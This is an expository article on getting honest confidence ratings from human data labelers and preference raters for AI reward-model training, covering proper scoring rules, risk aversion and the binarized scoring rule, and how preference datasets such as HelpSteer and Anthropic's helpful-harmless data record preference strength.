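# Getting honest confidence ratings from human data labelers and preference raters

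## What a confidence rating is and how a scoring rule pays for it

A rater, meaning a person who labels data or compares AI answers for pay, reads two answers that an AI system has given to the same question. She picks the first and adds that she is 80 percent sure. The 80 percent is a confidence rating: her stated probability that her choice is right. Developers use choices like hers to train AI systems, and some projects collect the confidence as well. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which deals with testing the automated judges of AI agents, raters compare two conversations on a single criterion, pick a side, and then enter 0 for a guess, 50 for leaning one way or 100 for certain. (These are not quite probabilities. Someone who guesses between two sides still has an even chance of being right.)

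A confidence rating is useful only if raters report what they believe, and economists have worked for decades on payment rules meant to encourage honest reports. Most tests of those rules involve lotteries and urns, so we can only infer how the results apply to people who compare AI answers.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Some goals are easier to recognize than to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one-to-two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on a typical pair, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Language model developers adopted the method. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes three steps: train a model that can follow users' questions,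 collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. The procedure is now one part of a longer training process, and Lambert says it mostly shapes style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Training pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. The model is then used in place of the raters, because no company can afford to have a person judge every answer that a language model produces during training. Errors in the raters' labels can therefore pass through the reward model into the finished system.

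To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers have scores r1 and r2, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the formula in this form. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means about 73 percent, and a gap of about 1.39 means 80 percent. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, in which a larger gap stands for a more reliable preference.

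### Why ask for the number as well as the choice

A plain choice shows only which option a rater prefers. Christiano and colleagues recorded each choice as full certainty for the chosen clip and each tie as an even split, so a rater who is 55 percent sure and one who is 99 percent sure produce the same record. To allow for mistakes, they assumed a constant 10 percent chance that the rater had answered any given comparison at random. Confidence ratings could replace that constant with a separate figure for each pair.

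An alternative to asking one rater for a confidence rating is to show the same pair to many raters and count their votes. That costs more money, and *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most existing datasets have too few raters per item to estimate a probability reliably. One rater's doubt can supply part of the missing information, but it differs from disagreement among raters, since ten raters may each be sure and still split six to four.

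A developer might also use the ratings to throw out doubtful labels. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled comparisons for a larger one. On one widely used preference dataset, the larger model scored 63.2 for accuracy when trained on all the small model's labels, 71.3 when trained on only the most confident 30 percent, and 61.8 when trained on human labels. The confidence ratings came from an AI model, which is not paid and does not get bored, so it is unclear whether ratings from people would sort labels as well.

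Confidence is easy to mix up with preference strength, which is how much better one answer is than the other. A rater can be certain that an answer without a typo beats the same answer with one, yet think the difference trivial. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected strength on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favored the same side in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Strength and reliability seem to go together in this small sample, but a developer who asks only about strength has not measured reliability.

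In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) want reward models to have information about how strongly raters prefer one response to another, but they infer it from signals such as response time rather than asking for it. They point out that asking takes extra effort from raters and that people have difficulty judging their own minds.

### Honest is not the same as calibrated

An honest report equals what the rater believes, and economists define belief exactly. In Healy's (2026) lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods*, a person has a belief of 80 percent in an event if she is indifferent between winning a prize when the event happens and winning the same prize with a known 80 percent chance.

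Calibration is how closely a rater's confidence ratings match the results. Of the items a calibrated rater marks 70 percent, about 70 percent turn out right. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call calibration a joint property of the forecasts and the events, so checking it requires both.

Suppose a rater marks 100 comparisons "90 percent sure" and means it every time, but only 70 of her choices are correct. She is honest but overconfident. A colleague has learned that about 70 percent of his choices are correct, so he writes 70 percent on every item, including the ones he is certain about and the ones he guessed. His ratings are calibrated, but they are dishonest on most items and useless for telling his good labels from his bad ones.

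Payment rules are meant to make raters report their beliefs honestly, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014) say in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs, that truth plays no role in their framework because they want only the belief the person holds. This limits a developer less than it might seem to. If the answers a rater honestly marks 90 percent turn out right 70 percent of the time, the developer can read her 90 as a 70. The meteorologist Glenn Brier drew much the same conclusion from 85 rain forecasts. He found that stated and observed probabilities were related, and that the forecaster needed to adjust his scale.

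### The quadratic scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that sets pay from the reported probability and what turned out to be true. The employer therefore needs a way to find out what was true, and the simplest is to use known-answer items, which are tasks whose correct answers the employer already has. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

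The best-known proper rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that they forecast something other than what they expected. He proposed penalizing the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. He tried the rule on ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster's average penalty was 0.19. A forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have received an average penalty of 0.42. The rule rewards forecasters for telling one occasion from another as well as for getting the overall frequency right.

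In the version that experimenters use for a single event, with a top payment of $1, a person who reports probability q receives

- 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens,
- 1 − q² if it does not.

Let the event be "the first answer is the right choice", and let p be the rater's real belief in it. Her expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²].

Multiply out and collect terms, and this becomes

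1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The rater cannot change p, and her report q appears only in the last term, which subtracts a square. The square is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report maximizes her expected pay. Healy reaches the same conclusion with calculus by showing that the derivative of expected pay, 2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q, is zero only at q = p.

The proof assumes the rater is risk neutral, meaning they care only about their average pay, not how much it varies. Most people in experiments are risk averse, and under this rule they do best by reporting a confidence closer to 50 percent than the one they hold.

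### What a wrong report costs

The last term of the formula also gives the penalty for dishonesty. A rater whose report differs from her belief by d loses d² in expected score. (Brier's original version adds up the squared distances for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles the loss to 2d².) A rater who believes 80 percent and says 90 loses an expected 0.1² = 0.01 of the prize, or one cent on the dollar. If she says 50, she loses nine cents.

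A rater who answers 50 percent to every item gets 75 cents per item, right or wrong, without reading anything. A rater who reads carefully, reaches 80 percent confidence and reports it can expect 84 cents, only 9 cents more. A bigger prize raises both amounts, but they remain 75 and 84 percent of the prize.

An employer can't fix this by picking a different proper rule either. Schlag and colleagues compare rules that pay within the same range and prove, under mild technical conditions, that every alternative to the quadratic rule gives weaker incentives around at least one belief, even if it gives stronger ones around others.

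The same arithmetic applies to an honest but overconfident rater. She believes she is 90 percent likely to be right, reports 90 percent, and expects to earn 91 cents per item. But she is right only 70 percent of the time, so she averages 75 cents, the same as if she had answered 50 percent on every item. If she reported 70 percent, she would average 79 cents. Brier thought forecasters would learn this from experience, and that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would soon learn he was "fooling nobody but himself". To learn it from her pay, a rater would have to see her results and notice an average difference of four cents per item.

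### Why a simpler rule fails

The quadratic rule takes some explaining, and an employer might prefer to pay in direct proportion to confidence: q if the rater was right, 1 − q if she was wrong. This linear rule sounds fair. A rater who says 80 percent gets 80 cents when she is right and 20 cents when she is wrong. Her expected pay is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1).

This is a straight line in q. When p is above one half, the line slopes upward, so each additional point of stated confidence raises her expected pay, up to 100 percent. For a rater whose actual confidence is 80 percent, the two rules compare as follows.

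| Report | Quadratic: pay if right | Quadratic: pay if wrong | Quadratic: expected pay | Linear: expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 70% | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.83 | $0.62 |
| 80% | $0.96 | $0.36 | $0.84 | $0.68 |
| 90% | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.83 | $0.74 |
| 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.80 | $0.80 |

Under the linear rule, she loses 12 cents on the dollar by answering honestly. This incentive to exaggerate is far stronger than the quadratic rule's incentive to be truthful for an error of the same size. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a linear score of this kind in forecasting is improper "despite its intuitive appeal".

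This rule distorts ratings most when raters are unsure, which is when the developer most needs accurate ones. A risk-neutral rater who is 55 percent sure does best to report 100, and so does one who is 99 percent sure. Their ratings then add no information beyond their choices, even though the developer has paid extra for them.

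## What labelers and preference raters are asked to report

A scoring rule pays a rater according to whether an event happens, so the employer has to tell her which event. The question "How confident are you?" doesn't specify the event. A rater comparing two answers could think it refers to her own certainty, the size of the difference between the answers, the choices of other raters or the verdict of an expert.

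Suppose a rater is comparing two answers to a user who asked why bread dough should rest before shaping. Both recommend twenty minutes. Answer A starts with the advice, while answer B first praises the question. The answers also give different chemical explanations, and the rater doesn't know which is correct. Her instructions are to choose the answer she would rather receive. She dislikes flattery, so she picks A.

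| Question | Her honest answer | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| How sure are you of your choice? | 95 percent | Her choice when she sees the pair again |
| How much better is A? | Slightly | No single event |
| What share of other raters would choose A? | 60 percent | A count of their choices |
| Would an expert choose A? | 50 percent | The expert's verdict |

The rater knows her own taste but thinks the difference is small. She expects a fair number of people to enjoy the compliment. A food chemist would probably decide by the explanation, and the rater can only guess how an expert would judge it. If a developer reads her 95 as the chance that an expert would agree, the resulting error doesn't come from dishonesty, and no payment rule can prevent it.

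The reverse also happens. If two answers recommend very different doses of a drug, a rater with no medical training may be certain that one is far better than the other but have no idea which one.

An employer can't use the quadratic rule directly to pay for reports of preference strength, because no later outcome makes "slightly better" true or false. The other three questions do have outcomes, but to learn them the employer must pay for a repeat judgment, more raters or an expert.

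### The scales in preference datasets

Many well-known preference datasets record how strongly raters prefer one reply to another. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a language model and choose between two replies at each turn. Workers used a row of buttons to record their choice and its strength. They chose the more helpful and honest reply for the helpfulness data. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful reply, so a strong preference meant that the chosen reply was much worse.

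The instructions told workers to use the buttons near the middle if two replies were equally helpful or unhelpful. A worker who couldn't tell which reply was better would probably have used the same buttons. The researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest level and weighted the rest equally.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used one label, "negligibly better or unsure", for both near-equal answers and rater uncertainty. This was the lowest level on its preference scale. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, and the share of pairs given this label rose sharply as its models improved. Meta attributes the rise to raters increasingly choosing between two equally good answers. Raters may also have found the more sophisticated answers harder to check, and we can't separate these explanations using the combined label.

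A year later, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) described four levels: "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "marginally better". The levels measured how much the rater preferred the chosen answer, and none of the labels mentioned being unsure. Meta trained only on pairs rated at the top two levels, which excludes pairs with a small but obvious difference, such as a single typo.

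For the 2024 round of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*) had raters compare two responses on a six-level scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a separate option for pairs in which neither response was valid. They left out a tie option to stop raters from staying neutral and make them look harder for differences.

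Three to five people rated each pair of responses. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings closest to one another, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. If two raters call the first response slightly better and one calls the second slightly better, the average rounds to zero. The average rounded to zero in 22 percent of the samples, and they excluded these from training as "low-confidence preferences". But the average doesn't measure anyone's confidence, since each of the three raters may have been certain.

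Raters often disagree even about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked for pairs on which raters favored different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. Such pairs made up about 39 percent of MultiPref, a dataset with four ratings per pair, and 24 percent of HelpSteer2, where the researchers inferred preferences from the scores of individual answers.

### What datasets collect now

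Practices vary across recent open datasets, though these datasets don't show what the largest AI companies now ask their own raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept NVIDIA's six levels and extended the collection to 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters. Raters also had to justify each choice in one or two sentences, which may show whether the choice was based on style or on a factual error.

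This larger collection gives reason to doubt that all raters use the levels the same way. Raters from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, judged answers to general, scientific and programming questions, and their combined ratings clustered around "better" in each direction. Raters from another vendor, Translated, judged answers to questions in languages other than English, and their ratings clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, and that the multilingual questions may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between answers. A developer who combined the two sets could mistake a difference in how raters use the scale for a difference in answer quality.

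One remedy is to define the rating words numerically. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer the answer. Raters then report that share, and a developer can train on a target of 0.75, called a soft label, instead of 1.

This changes which pairs get which label. Almost everyone would prefer the answer without the typo, so under the new guideline the rater should rate it higher than "slightly better", even if she thinks the typo hardly matters. In the bread example, 60 percent falls between "same" and "slightly better". Raters who go by the ordinary meaning of the labels instead of the definition will give the developer wrong numbers in both cases.

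Some projects record disagreement as a property of the pair of responses being compared. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the instructions for AI models that label preferences include how objective and how controversial each comparison is. Developers can use these attributes to identify preferences that may not be widely shared, without asking anyone to factor that into a confidence rating.

Some researchers still use the word "confidence" ambiguously. In *WorldJen* (2026), seven people compared AI-generated videos and called their choice "much", "clearly" or "slightly" better. *WorldJen* describes these options as a "three-level confidence signal" and also as a measure of preference strength. "Clearly better" could reasonably mean that the rater was sure of the choice or that the chosen video was better by a wide margin.

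A few projects, like *PADMÉ*, ask about confidence separately. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to programming questions on behalf of a described user, gave an overall preference and then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Their instructions said that correctness was not the criterion, so high confidence meant that the rater was sure which answer suited the described user better. A developer couldn't check that judgment by running the code.

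Some datasets still record only the rater's choice. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 comparisons of AI-built websites. Each user asked two anonymous models for a website, tried both results for one to ten minutes and voted for one. The researchers removed ties. Users know best which version they like, so asking whether an expert would confirm their vote makes less sense here than it would for medical answers.

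### Whether raters know which of their choices are reliable

The obvious way to test raters' calibration would be to have them give the probability that each of their answers is correct on items with known answers, then compare those probabilities with the share they got right. Preference-strength labels can't replace that test, but they give some indirect evidence.

The three-day repeat judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offer evidence about how certain raters were of their own choices. Participants who had first called an answer "much better" favored the same side again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (59 percent) for "slightly better." The gap is in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 points, so chance could explain it. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so random answers would have matched the original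 side less than half the time.

The 74 percent would be rather low even if it held up in a larger sample. A rater who says "much better" sounds certain, yet about one in four such choices in this study did not reappear after three days. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, based on their own personal information, so they didn't have to guess at someone else's needs.

HelpSteer2 offers a check on whether strength labels measure differences in quality. Raters first scored each answer separately for helpfulness and then compared the two. The combined preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the helpfulness scores. But the same people gave both ratings in the same session and may have tried to keep them consistent, so the correlation doesn't show that an independent rater would see the same difference.

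Independent raters agreed only moderately. Their raw preferences had a Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. Kappa rose to 0.878 after the researchers removed outlying ratings, pairs with wide disagreement and pairs that averaged zero. Because the higher figure describes only the data that remained, the lower one is more relevant to a rater asked how likely another rater is to agree with her on a new pair.

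Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref to compare two measures of preference strength for training a reward model, how strong a rater said their preference was and how much all four raters agreed. Using agreement raised the model's score on a standard test by 3.0 percentage points over training on choices alone. Using stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

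People may still be able to judge the strength of their own preferences. MultiPref offered only two strength labels, "clear" and "slight", and the method needed pairs of comparisons that the same rater had labeled differently. A third of the comparisons couldn't be paired, so their strength labels went unused. Agreement between raters also had the advantage of drawing on four people's judgments.

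The agreement score also mixed how strongly raters felt with how many of them agreed. A clear preference counted as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, opposing preferences were subtracted, and the total was divided by four. Four raters who all slightly prefer A produce a score of 0.5, and so do three who clearly prefer A and one who clearly prefers B.

The Anthropic data provide a rough benchmark for agreement with better-informed judges. Bai and colleagues found that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same reply about 63 percent of the time, on roughly 320 comparisons that Bai's team suspected were unrepresentative. A worker who predicted 90 percent agreement with the researchers would have been badly overconfident. She might still have been perfectly calibrated if she had instead reported being 90 percent sure which reply she personally preferred, because the 63 percent figure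 measures only agreement with the researchers.

Liu and colleagues assume only that the labels for any given pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first answer, which is weaker than assuming that each rater is accurate. If that share is 80 percent and the only labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, the assumption holds when 60 percent of raters choose 1 and 40 percent choose 0.5, even though no rater reports 0.8. They compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average was off by one pound.

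The assumption makes soft labels from single raters attractive, because errors can cancel across a large dataset even when each pair is rated only once. It fails if raters share a bias. The difference between the two HelpSteer3 vendors suggests this may happen in practice. If every rater from a vendor tends to choose stronger labels, that tendency does not cancel. A developer could test the assumption by collecting several labels for each pair in a small part of the dataset and comparing their average with the vote among a separate, larger group.

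### Whether there is a preference to be sure about

A more basic objection is that raters may have no stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research in which people readily answer questions they have no opinion on. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to questions on several political issues bore little relation to their answers to the same questions months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

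The researchers looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI replies, sometimes scoring the same reply to the same message more than once. In 44 cases, the same person's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a simple reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

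Those proportions describe only ratings that had proved inconsistent, so they don't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they would count any inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes.

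In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests they considered equivalent despite different wording. The same person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71 percent of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. This is fairly direct evidence that wording affects ratings, though it comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent.

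In the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. This result relies on a different measure of inconsistency.

1. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept the labels on which all three models agreed.
2. For each person who had rated at least five requests in a theme, they calculated the variance of those ratings.
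3. They divided it by the variance expected if they drew the same number of requests at random from everything that person had rated. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings within a theme were as scattered as a random selection.
4. They split raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew five people per request from each group and from everyone, and classified a request as harmful or harmless by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line.

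The more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters do more than add random noise, since including them makes the combined judgment more permissive.

But this measure never compares two ratings of the same request. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a question about how locks work and 90 to a request for help with a burglary. If both fall under the same theme, distinguishing between them raises her ratio. Someone who gives 90 to everything about crime and 10 to everything about finance gets a low ratio, though he may barely be reading the requests. The harsher half could contain more people who judge by topic, and removing the others might not bring the majority closer to anyone's real values.

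The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. "Removing inconsistent raters" means removing half of the raters, and removing a random half would also change some majorities. In the appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues report that 17 classifications changed when they used only the more consistent raters and 11 changed with only the less consistent ones. They don't explain how they got 18.6 percent from these counts.

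They do answer several objections to their broader argument. They argue that carelessness does not fully explain raters' inconsistency, which persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and type of content. They answer the suggestion that better statistical models of noise could solve the problem by arguing that a response with no preference behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on wording. They accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across preference datasets or whether filtering raters improves the finished reward model.

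The objection is weaker for many ordinary comparisons than for ratings of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than judging an abstract quality. The doubt is greatest for contested or unfamiliar questions, where a developer might most want a confidence rating.

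A confidence rating could still be useful when a rater's preference is weak or absent. If she would choose A in three out of four contexts, Ghafouri and colleagues regard that as a weak but measurable preference, and her honest confidence that she would choose A again is 75 percent. If she has no preference, it is 50 percent. A forced choice hides this difference, so they recommend an "unsure" option that carries no penalty, whereas NVIDIA makes raters pick a side. The option only helps if raters notice that they have no preference. Someone who forms an opinion while reading the question may feel quite sure of it, and only showing them the same pair again would reveal that the opinion didn't last.

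## How risk aversion distorts a paid report, and paying in chances of winning as the remedy

A rater who knows exactly how sure she is may still do better by reporting a different number. The proof for the quadratic rule assumed that she is risk neutral. If she is risk averse, her best report also depends on how she values money.

### The best report for a risk-averse rater

Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function u, which gives the value a person places on each amount of money. For a risk-averse person, each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, so the slope of the function, written u′, falls as pay rises. A rater with belief p who reports q, for a top payment of $1, has expected utility

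p · u(1 − (1 − q)²) + (1 − p) · u(1 − q²).

If she raises q slightly, her pay rises at the rate 2(1 − q) if she is right and falls at the rate 2q if she is wrong. At the best report, the gain and the loss in expected utility are equal:

p · 2(1 − q) · u′(pay if right) = (1 − p) · 2q · u′(pay if wrong).

Rearranging gives

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(pay if right) / u′(pay if wrong)].

The left side is the odds she reports, and p/(1 − p) is the odds she believes. For a risk-neutral rater, an extra cent is worth the same at any level of pay, so the last factor equals 1 and she reports honestly. For a risk-averse rater, an extra cent is worth less when her pay is higher. If she thinks she is probably right, she earns more when she is right than when she is wrong, so the last factor is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes.

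Suppose her utility is the square root of her pay, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much to her. She believes 80 percent and has no other wealth. The equation becomes

q/(1 − q) = 4 × √[(1 − q²) / (1 − (1 − q)²)],

and the solution is about 0.74. She now gets 93 cents if she is right and 46 cents if she is wrong, compared with 96 and 36 cents for the honest report. Her average pay falls by only 0.4 cents. That is a cheap way to get ten cents more in the bad outcome.

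The same rater would report about 58 percent when she believes 60, and 83 when she believes 90. She would still report 50 and 100 honestly. Armantier and Treich (2010) prove in *Eliciting Beliefs* that a risk-averse person's best report always rises with her belief, whichever proper rule the employer uses, so a developer could use her ratings to rank her labels from most to least reliable. Comparing different raters is harder, since a 74 might come from a risk-neutral rater who believes 74 or from a risk-averse one who believes 80.

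### Why a few cents should hardly matter

The example assumed that the rater has no other money. If she has $10,000 in savings and sees the payment as a small addition to them, an extra cent is worth almost exactly the same to her whether she is right or wrong. With the same square-root utility, her best report is 79.9995 percent. Even with only $100 in savings, it is 79.95 percent.

When payments are small, risk aversion can therefore distort reports only if people judge each payment on its own. Someone who thought about a whole day's pay would have little reason to distort her reports. For example, an honest rater who labels 500 items for at most one cent each, and is 80 percent sure every time, expects to earn $4.20, with a standard deviation of about five cents if her mistakes are independent.

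Smaller payments aren't guaranteed to remove the distortion, though Healy lists them among the solutions that the statistician Leonard Savage offered in 1971. The square-root rater with no other wealth reports 74 percent whether the top payment is one cent or $1,000, because multiplying both payments by the same number leaves the ratio of slopes unchanged.

Relative risk aversion is a person's aversion to gambles that put a given share of her income at risk. Armantier and Treich show that if it rises with income, bigger payments pull her reports further toward 50 percent, and if it falls with income, smaller payments do. Someone who takes her existing wealth into account will report almost honestly once the payments are close enough to zero, but her reports can first become less honest as the payments shrink.

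### What happened when the payments rose

Armantier and Treich tested this in 2009 with 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso, where a research budget could buy unusually large incentives. Each participant considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3 to 90 percent. For each event, they chose one of 149 numbered options. Each option offered one payment if the event happened and another if it didn't, both calculated from the quadratic rule. The instructions didn't mention beliefs or probabilities. At the end, the experimenter picked one event at random, rolled the dice and paid for that event only.

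Between 41 and 48 people took part in each version of the experiment. The top payment was about $9 in the basic version and about $88 in another, slightly more than the average monthly starting salary for a local graduate. In a third version, participants answered as if the large payments were real but received a flat fee of about $7.

The table shows results for the simplest events, such as a number from 1 to 25 coming up out of 100. A slope of 1 would mean reports rose point for point with the true probability. The last column follows from the curves Armantier and Treich fitted to the answers.

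| Version | Slope near the middle | Typical report for an 80 percent event |
|---|---|---|
| Top payment about $9 | 0.74 | 74% |
| Top payment about $88 | 0.29 | 61% |
| Imaginary payments, flat fee | 0.90 | 78% |
| $9, plus about $4 if the event happens | 0.62 | 69% |
| $9, plus about $18 if the event happens | 0.52 | 64% |
| $9, plus a chance to bet at double the money | 0.54 | 69% |
| $9, plus a chance to bet at four times the money | 0.50 | 64% |

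Multiplying the payments by ten made the reports much worse. Two of the ten simplest events had probabilities of 3 and 5 percent, so an honest participant would have made two very low reports. With the $9 payments, participants averaged 1.1 reports below 7 or above 93 percent, and with the $88 payments they made almost none.

The $9 result is harder to explain with standard theory. A participant with $1,000 and square-root utility should have reported 79.96 percent for the 80 percent event, but the typical report was 74 percent. Confusion about the dice can't be the whole reason, because people who played with the same dice for imaginary money reported 78 percent. The participants seem to have judged the payment apart from their existing wealth.

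Risk aversion doesn't explain all of the distortion. For events whose probabilities were the same but harder to calculate, such as two dice adding up to between 2 and 6, the slope with the $9 payments was only 0.49. Armantier and Treich suggest that people may treat a probability they find hard to calculate as if it were unknown, and dislike it for that reason. If raters react the same way, their reports will be furthest from their beliefs on the most difficult comparisons.

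The flat fee produced the least biased reports but also the noisiest. Individual errors had a standard deviation of 13 points, compared with 11 for the $9 payments, and participants more often put events in the wrong order. Armantier and Treich think imaginary payments may be better for researchers who will accept more noise in return for less bias. That could suit a developer who averages many ratings, since averaging reduces random errors but not a shared pull toward 50 percent.

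### Other money riding on the answer

So far the rater's pay has depended only on her score. In practice an employer may also pay a bonus for correct choices. A risk-averse rater can then use the confidence payment as insurance, because reporting less confidence raises that payment when she is wrong and loses the bonus. In the square-root example, a $1 bonus lowers her best report from 74 to 68 percent.

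Armantier and Treich tested the effect of having a stake in an event by paying some participants a bonus if it happened. Reports for likely events fell, as theory predicts for risk-averse people, and fell further with the larger bonus, but the effect was smaller than predicted. With the $4 bonus, reports should in theory have equaled the true probability at 25 percent, but they did so at about 43 percent. With the $18 bonus, reports should have been too low at every probability, but they matched the true probability at 39 percent. The bonuses had little visible effect on reports for the least likely events. Raters mostly report on answers they think are right, so they would usually be in the range where the distortion is large.

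A person can also create her own stake by hedging, which means choosing one paid action to offset the risk in another. In two versions of the experiment, participants received about $4 and could bet any part of it on the event. According to the theory, within a certain range of beliefs, a risk-averse person always reports 50 percent if the bet pays double and 25 percent if it pays quadruple. She adjusts her bet as her belief changes and uses the scoring rule only to even out her income.

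The participants didn't go that far. They bet more on likely events and reported lower probabilities for them, but they also bet something on unlikely events and held money back on near-certain ones. Healy, summarizing an earlier survey, lists the paper as having found very little hedging. The fitted curves suggest more hedging, with reports for the 80 percent event five points lower when the bet paid double and ten points lower when it paid four times as much.

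Raters could also hedge between items. Suppose two comparisons both depend on whether the same chemical explanation is correct. A rater who doesn't know could favor the explanation in one comparison and reject it in the other, which guarantees her one correct answer but gives the developer two contradictory labels. If the employer pays for only one item, picked at random, she gains nothing by hedging. Armantier and Treich describe a similar proposal to pay for either a person's decision or her prediction, chosen at random. They consider such methods promising but mostly unproven.

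None of this helps with a stake the employer doesn't know about. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by the economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that unobserved stakes make it impossible to recover unbiased beliefs from people's choices between bets.

### Paying in chances of a fixed prize

Researchers can estimate people's attitudes to risk and correct their reports afterwards, or they can try to remove the reason for shading. The binarized scoring rule does the second by paying in chances of winning a prize instead of in money. With a prize of $8, it works as follows.

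1. The rater chooses an answer and reports q, her probability that the choice is right.
2. The employer checks the choice against the known answer.
3. If she was right, she gets a lottery ticket that wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If she was wrong, her ticket wins with probability 1 − q².
4. A random draw decides whether she receives $8 or nothing.

A rater who believes 80 percent faces these lotteries:

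| Report | Chance of $8 if right | Chance of $8 if wrong | Overall chance of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |

These are the numbers of the ordinary quadratic rule with percentages in place of cents. The difference is that she can no longer soften a bad outcome, because she receives either $8 or nothing. If P is her overall chance of winning, her expected utility is

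u($0) + P × [u($8) − u($0)].

If she prefers $8 to nothing, she wants P to be as large as possible, whatever the shape of u. P follows the same formula as expected pay under the ordinary rule, so it is largest when q = p. Risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-loving raters should therefore all report honestly.

The incentive to report honestly is as weak as under the ordinary rule. Reporting 70 instead of 80 lowers her chance of winning from 84 to 83 percent, which costs her eight cents on average.

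Healy traces the idea of paying in chances of winning to work by Savage and the statistician Cedric Smith in the 1950s and 1960s. Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, gave the rule its name and a general proof. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) calls this way of paying standard in recent work.

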